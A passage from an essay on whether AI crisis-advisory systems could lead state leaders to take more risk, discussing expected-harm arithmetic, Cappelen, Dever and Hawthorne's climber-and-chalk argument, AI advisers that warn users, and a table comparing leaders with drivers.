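The harm from a war is also not capped the way the harm from a single car crash is, so counting wars can be misleading. Suppose that 100 confrontations lead to 4 wars on average, and that 1 war in 100 becomes a catastrophe a thousand times worse than the others. If an ordinary war does 1 unit of harm, the expected harm is about 44 units, of which 40 come from the rare catastrophe. Suppose AI then halves the chance that a confrontation leads to an ordinary war but leaves the chance of a catastrophe unchanged, and leaders enter 10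 per cent more confrontations. The expected number of wars falls from 4 to 2.2, but expected harm rises to about 46 units. A government could see fewer wars for decades and conclude that the system was a success.

The same arithmetic could favour AI. A system that prevented most catastrophic wars but no small ones would be extremely valuable, even if it led leaders to enter twice as many confrontations.

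### The climber and the chalk

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety*, argue that protection can do harm by postponing a failure. They are writing about AI powerful enough to threaten humanity, but their example is a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet above the ground, she asks for chalk to help her climb higher. It would be wrong to give it to her, because she will break a few bones if she falls now but may die if she falls from higher up.

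Cappelen and colleagues' argument has three factual premises: a failure will happen, failures get worse as the system becomes more powerful, and safety measures allow it to become more powerful before it first fails. They accept that the argument doesn't apply to measures such as sterilising surgical instruments, and they leave open whether it applies to nuclear safety. The argument works even if the climber doesn't feel safer. Among leaders, however, risk compensation could be the reason later failures are worse. If leaders let confrontations intensify because they trust AI, the first one it fails to contain will begin with more forces already in place.

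The argument is weak because it compares the size of the first failure and leaves out how often failures happen. If AI halves the number of wars, total harm rises only if each remaining war is more than twice as bad. Cappelen and colleagues discuss a case that illustrates this. A terrorist plans to destroy a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000 and then a city of 400,000, and you can save only the village. You should obviously save it, even though the first successful attack will then be much larger.

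They reply that we can't be sure the larger disasters would happen anyway. Destroying the village might lead the town to improve its defences, and a small AI disaster might lead people to take precautions against a bigger one. A limited war could frighten two governments into settling their dispute. But this would justify withholding a system only if there were good evidence that the lesson would prevent more harm than the war caused. Cappelen and colleagues themselves doubt that people would learn fast enough from AI disasters to keep up with the growing danger.

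It's also doubtful that failure is certain, because governments can stop having confrontations, just as the climber can climb down. If each confrontation has a 2 per cent chance of becoming a war, there is an 87 per cent chance of at least one war in a hundred confrontations, but governments don't have to enter that many. A reader on the forum LessWrong, who admits to having only skimmed *AI Safety*, objects similarly that the paper overlooks the main safety measure people are arguing for, which is to pause or halt. For a crisis system, the equivalent would be advice to end the confrontation.

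Cappelen and colleagues also consider fixing handles to the rock face. Handles make a fall less likely and give the climber something to grab if she falls, so they could be worth providing even though she climbs higher. An AI system that keeps drones inside an agreed area after shooting has started is more like a handle. An optimistic forecast is more like chalk, since it may encourage a leader to go further but gives no protection if it is wrong. The argument is therefore a good reason to ask what happens when a system fails, but it does not justify going without protection.

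Some disasters also have a limit to how bad they can get. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that this is true of AI, but a nuclear confrontation may come close to such a limit. If two countries could already destroy each other, postponing the war adds years of peace with little or no added destruction.

### A device that gives advice

Unlike a seat belt, an AI adviser could warn its user that he is taking more risk because he has its protection. This is the only difference between leaders and drivers that could directly prevent risk compensation. For example, the adviser could tell a president that the blockade he is considering is riskier than anything he would have ordered without the system, and that the extra danger outweighs the protection.

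To do this, the system would have to allow for the effect of its own advice. Suppose it estimates that a blockade with five ships has a 2 per cent chance of leading to war, and the president, reassured, sends fifteen. The estimate may have been right for five ships, but it no longer applies. A better system would recalculate for fifteen and show the president the result before he gave the order. CSET recommends that systems include measures of their own confidence and that people keep the job of interpreting an adversary's intentions, both of which would make it harder to mistake an estimate for a certainty.

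Renic describes why some people hope AI could restrain governments. Throughout history, countries at war have overestimated their chances of winning and underestimated their losses. A system without anger, old grievances or groupthink might identify wars that nobody should start.

Renic is more worried that AI will encourage action. People often prefer acting to doing nothing even when acting isn't rational, like goalkeepers who dive for a penalty when they could stay where they are. Renic thinks that working closely with machines could strengthen this habit. He cites a report that Israeli personnel using Lavender, an AI system that identifies targets, normally spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing. As he acknowledges, the parallel isn't perfect. Those personnel were approving targets during a war, not deciding whether to start one, and a hurried check looks more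 like automation complacency than risk compensation.

A leader can also ignore an adviser or replace it with a more agreeable one. Drivers pay less attention to a warning system after false alarms, and a president may likewise stop listening after hearing "this could lead to war" twenty times. We also cannot assume that an AI adviser will be cautious, since none of the language models in Payne's nuclear simulations chose to make concessions.

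A system that controls forces could do more than warn. If it stops drones from crossing a line, the leader can't offset that protection by flying them further. But someone has to set the line, and a leader who trusts the system may set it closer to the rival.

### Which differences matter most

The table shows how each difference could affect leaders, compared with drivers.

| Difference | Likelihood of compensation | Harm if it happens |
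|---|---|---|
| The rival reacts | Lower if the leader expects it | Higher, unless the rival yields |
| Leaders create danger on purpose | Higher | Higher |
| Both sides believe in containment | Higher in the mixed equilibrium | Higher |
| Crises are rare | Lower at first | Higher, because mistakes last longer |
| Leaders decide in groups | Either | Either |
| Other people bear the harm, which can be enormous | Either | Much higher |
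| The system gives advice | Lower if it warns, higher if it reassures | Either |

The analogy with drivers is weaker mainly because crises are rare and state leaders decide in groups. These differences affect how people come to trust a device and how freely they can act on that trust, so we can't apply the amount of compensation among Munich taxi drivers, or an average across road studies, to heads of government. An AI adviser that warns against extra risk would weaken the analogy further, but only if leaders listened to it.

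The worry is stronger for state leaders than for ordinary drivers because leaders face rivals who react, and because brinkmanship gives them a reason to restore danger that a safety measure has reduced. The scale of the possible harm also strengthens the worry. One war could do more harm than all the others combined, so even a small offset could matter a great deal. These reasons come mostly from theory, though. Johnson says that his arguments, like Schelling's, are mostly deductive because there is so little evidence on how nuclear crises escalate.
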